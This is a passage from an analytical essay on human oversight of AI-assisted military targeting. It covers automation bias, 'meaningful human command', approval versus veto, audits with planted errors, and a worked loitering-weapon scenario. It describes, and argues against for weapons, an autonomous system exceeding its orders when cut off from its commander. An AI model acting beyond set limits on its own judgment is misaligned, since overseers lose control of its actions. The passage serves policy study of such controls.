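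Faster software may not give people more time to decide. A nuclear missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch, and some planners hope that faster AI detection would give leaders longer to think. But leaders would have to check any alarm, since one false alarm could be catastrophic. If AI saves four minutes and checking its output takes five, leaders have one minute less to decide. In Gaza, faster software reportedly added to the pressure on reviewers. According to press reports cited by Amoroso and colleagues, the number of potential targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day.

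Amoroso and colleagues recommend software that slows people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility from design to use, and training that encourages scepticism. They would put these measures in a treaty or, failing that, in national military manuals. They don't test the measures on targeting staff, but aviation research provides some evidence about training. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the automation had failed to report. Such training might help an officer reject a wrong label on a truck, but not notice that a school is missing from the map.

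### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think control is the wrong goal. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would treat autonomous machines in a similar way. They argue that direct control depends on radio links an enemy can jam, and removes the speed that makes autonomy useful. They add that armies already have ways to hold units accountable for delegated decisions.

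Devitt proposed "advance control directives" in a 2023 paper. These would define beforehand what a machine may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions for their care in case they become unable to speak.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their own version with an uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report any route change that adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, and to include a recommendation. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 percent, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the soldier, and the commander approves when the message finally arrives, which Hepworth and colleagues present as a success.

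An ambulance that loses contact with its commander should probably be allowed to exceed its orders to achieve what the commander wanted, since waiting could kill the patient. The same rule would be dangerous for a weapon. If the radio failed, a drone confined to one valley might follow a launcher into the next one because the commander wanted the launcher destroyed. The limit would then apply only while someone could enforce it. Human subordinates sometimes exceed their orders too, but they can understand why a limit exists and can be put on trial. Meaningful human command is acceptable for weapons only if the limits take priority over the mission, so that a weapon that loses contact may do less than its orders allow but never more. Devitt's directives seem closer to this.

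### Making a decision or correcting one

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes people who are needed to make a decision from people who can correct it. It compares an approval requirement to a gate and a veto to a switch.

Requiring human approval is safer when the person is absent or cut off, because the weapon can't fire without it, but the requirement is useless if the person approves everything. Baum and Laux argue that someone with the information and power to correct a process may protect people better than someone who approves decisions without scrutiny. They also warn that approvers find it harder to view the process critically because they are part of it.

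One proposed remedy is to divide oversight among several people. One officer could approve individual attacks while another, outside the targeting cell, looks for patterns and can suspend the software. When the first officer is shown a doubtful truck at dusk, the second might see that 12 of the last 40 trucks identified as launchers at dusk were not launchers, and stop the software from nominating any more until engineers have retested it.

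### Which measures work?

An army can ask officers to record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. In experiments with single decisions, this and other measures that interrupt automatic acceptance have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

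Officers may also abandon a good first judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study, pathologists made their own estimates and then moved about halfway towards the AI's on average. The AI influenced them whether its advice was better or worse than their own judgment, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. An army should therefore record an officer's first judgment and require a second look when it differs sharply from the software's.

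Independent evidence has to be easy to use. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A new drone image beside the original would probably help an officer more than a page of the software's reasoning. An article in The Cove also proposes a warning label for recommendations based on data of unknown origin, supplied by an ally, or produced by a recently updated model. The label would require more documentation and could trigger a review afterwards, but it wouldn't stop a strike.

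The evidence on adding a second approver is discouraging. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews missed unreported problems and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. People may also make less effort when they work after a reliable partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of image inspection, reports that earlier research did not find this effect when the partner was moderately reliable. A second officer should therefore work from different evidence and not see the first officer's decision. The article in The Cove proposes requiring a second authority only above a set threshold, such as a given probability of civilian harm, and limiting the delay. If the second officer doesn't answer in time, a planned strike should wait.

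Reviewers' workload should be limited. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of human control, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity. Still, careful review may need fewer people than commanders fear. Even at an hour per target, 17 reviewers working six hours each could check 100 targets a day. If there are more targets than the staff can review, the extra ones have to wait.

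Audits are less effective if officers regard them as paperwork. In a flight-simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though their attitude may not have been the cause. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so auditors should rely on a recording of what was on the screen, not the officer's memory of it.

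Auditors can also insert known errors into the list of targets and count how many the officers catch. This matters because human review doesn't automatically improve results. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. The paper recommends measuring how often reviewers succeed or openly stating the success rate the designers assumed. An officer who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. The planted targets must not be able to reach a weapon, in case an officer approves one.

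A physical break between the software that recommends targets and the firing circuit would prevent a software fault or a hidden change of settings from removing the need for human approval. The computer that proposes targets would have no connection through which it could fire, so a person would have to enter the target at a separate console and close a switch. There seem to be no published experiments on how well this works in weapons, so the case for it rests on engineering logic. The break wouldn't stop an officer from approving a false target, and copying coordinates by hand could introduce new errors. The second console should therefore show the location on a map before the switch will work.

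### Thirty minutes over a radar site

Suppose a brigade wants to clear a path for its aircraft. It sends four loitering weapons to attack air-defence radars in a box five kilometres square for 30 minutes. The Red Cross has called for limits on the duration, scope and scale of such attacks, and the orders could apply them like this:

| | People fix before launch | The weapon may decide | What must end the attack |
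| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The signals of two types of military radar | Which matching radar to attack | The signal stops or no longer matches |
| Place | The box, except for a village and the kilometre around it | Its route and angle of dive | It leaves the permitted area or can't confirm its position |
| Time | 30 minutes | When to dive | A timer separate from the targeting software runs out |
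| Scale | Four weapons with one warhead each | Which radar each weapon takes | All four have struck |
| Contact | Who may recall the weapons | Nothing | A recall order |

A weapon that had to stop would fly to an empty field chosen beforehand and disarm itself. If the weapon lost the signal during a dive, it would climb away and could resume its search while time remained.

The expected harm depends heavily on whether the strike lands in the village. Suppose 500 people live in the box and the warhead is dangerous within 50 metres, an area of about 0.008 square kilometres. If the people were spread evenly, each strike would endanger 0.16 people on average. But if 400 of them live in a village covering half a square kilometre, a strike there would endanger about six people, while a strike elsewhere would endanger about 0.03. The commander can't rely on the average, because the enemy may put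 a radar in the village.

A drone image taken at launch soon goes out of date because people move. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the box in seven and a half minutes. If the box contains a busy road, the commander should exclude the road or shorten the attack. Staff also have to check that no airport, weather station or ship uses a signal the weapon could mistake for a military one.

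No one approves each radar individually, but the attack could still meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. It tracks the commander's concern for the village, because the weapon won't attack a radar there. It meets the tracing condition if the commander has seen the test results, understands what the weapon can't detect and accepts responsibility. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose definition DiNapoli quotes, would probably object. Its definition requires full awareness of the target area and a way to abort quickly, and jamming could remove both.

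A recall order therefore can't be the only way to end the attack. The timer and the boundary have to work without a radio link and override the mission. If the time limit is 30 minutes, the weapon must not attack in the 31st, even if it finds a perfect target.

### The cost in speed

The obvious objection is that an army buys such software to act faster than its enemy, and every check uses up some of the time saved. A launcher may escape during a ten-minute review and kill soldiers an hour later. Amoroso and colleagues reply that law and ethics require armies to resist the demand for more speed, but that may not persuade an officer whose unit is under fire.

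But many of the measures take no time during an attack. Staff set the weapon's limits, train the approvers and decide how to treat refusals before the attack, and audit approvals after it. A fixed time limit may do little harm even when the enemy knows about it. A radar crew can avoid the loitering weapons by switching off their radar for half an hour, but the brigade's aircraft can then pass unseen, which was the purpose of the attack.

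Checking independent evidence and getting a second person's approval take time, but often much less than the software saves. If analysts needed three hours to find a launcher and software finds it in five minutes, adding a ten-minute review brings the total to 15 minutes, still 12 times faster. If proper checks remove most of the time saved, the army was saving much of that time by not checking.

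Some valid targets will still escape. An army can reduce that loss by matching the checks to the risk, with a brief review for a known military radar in an empty field and a longer one for a person or a building.
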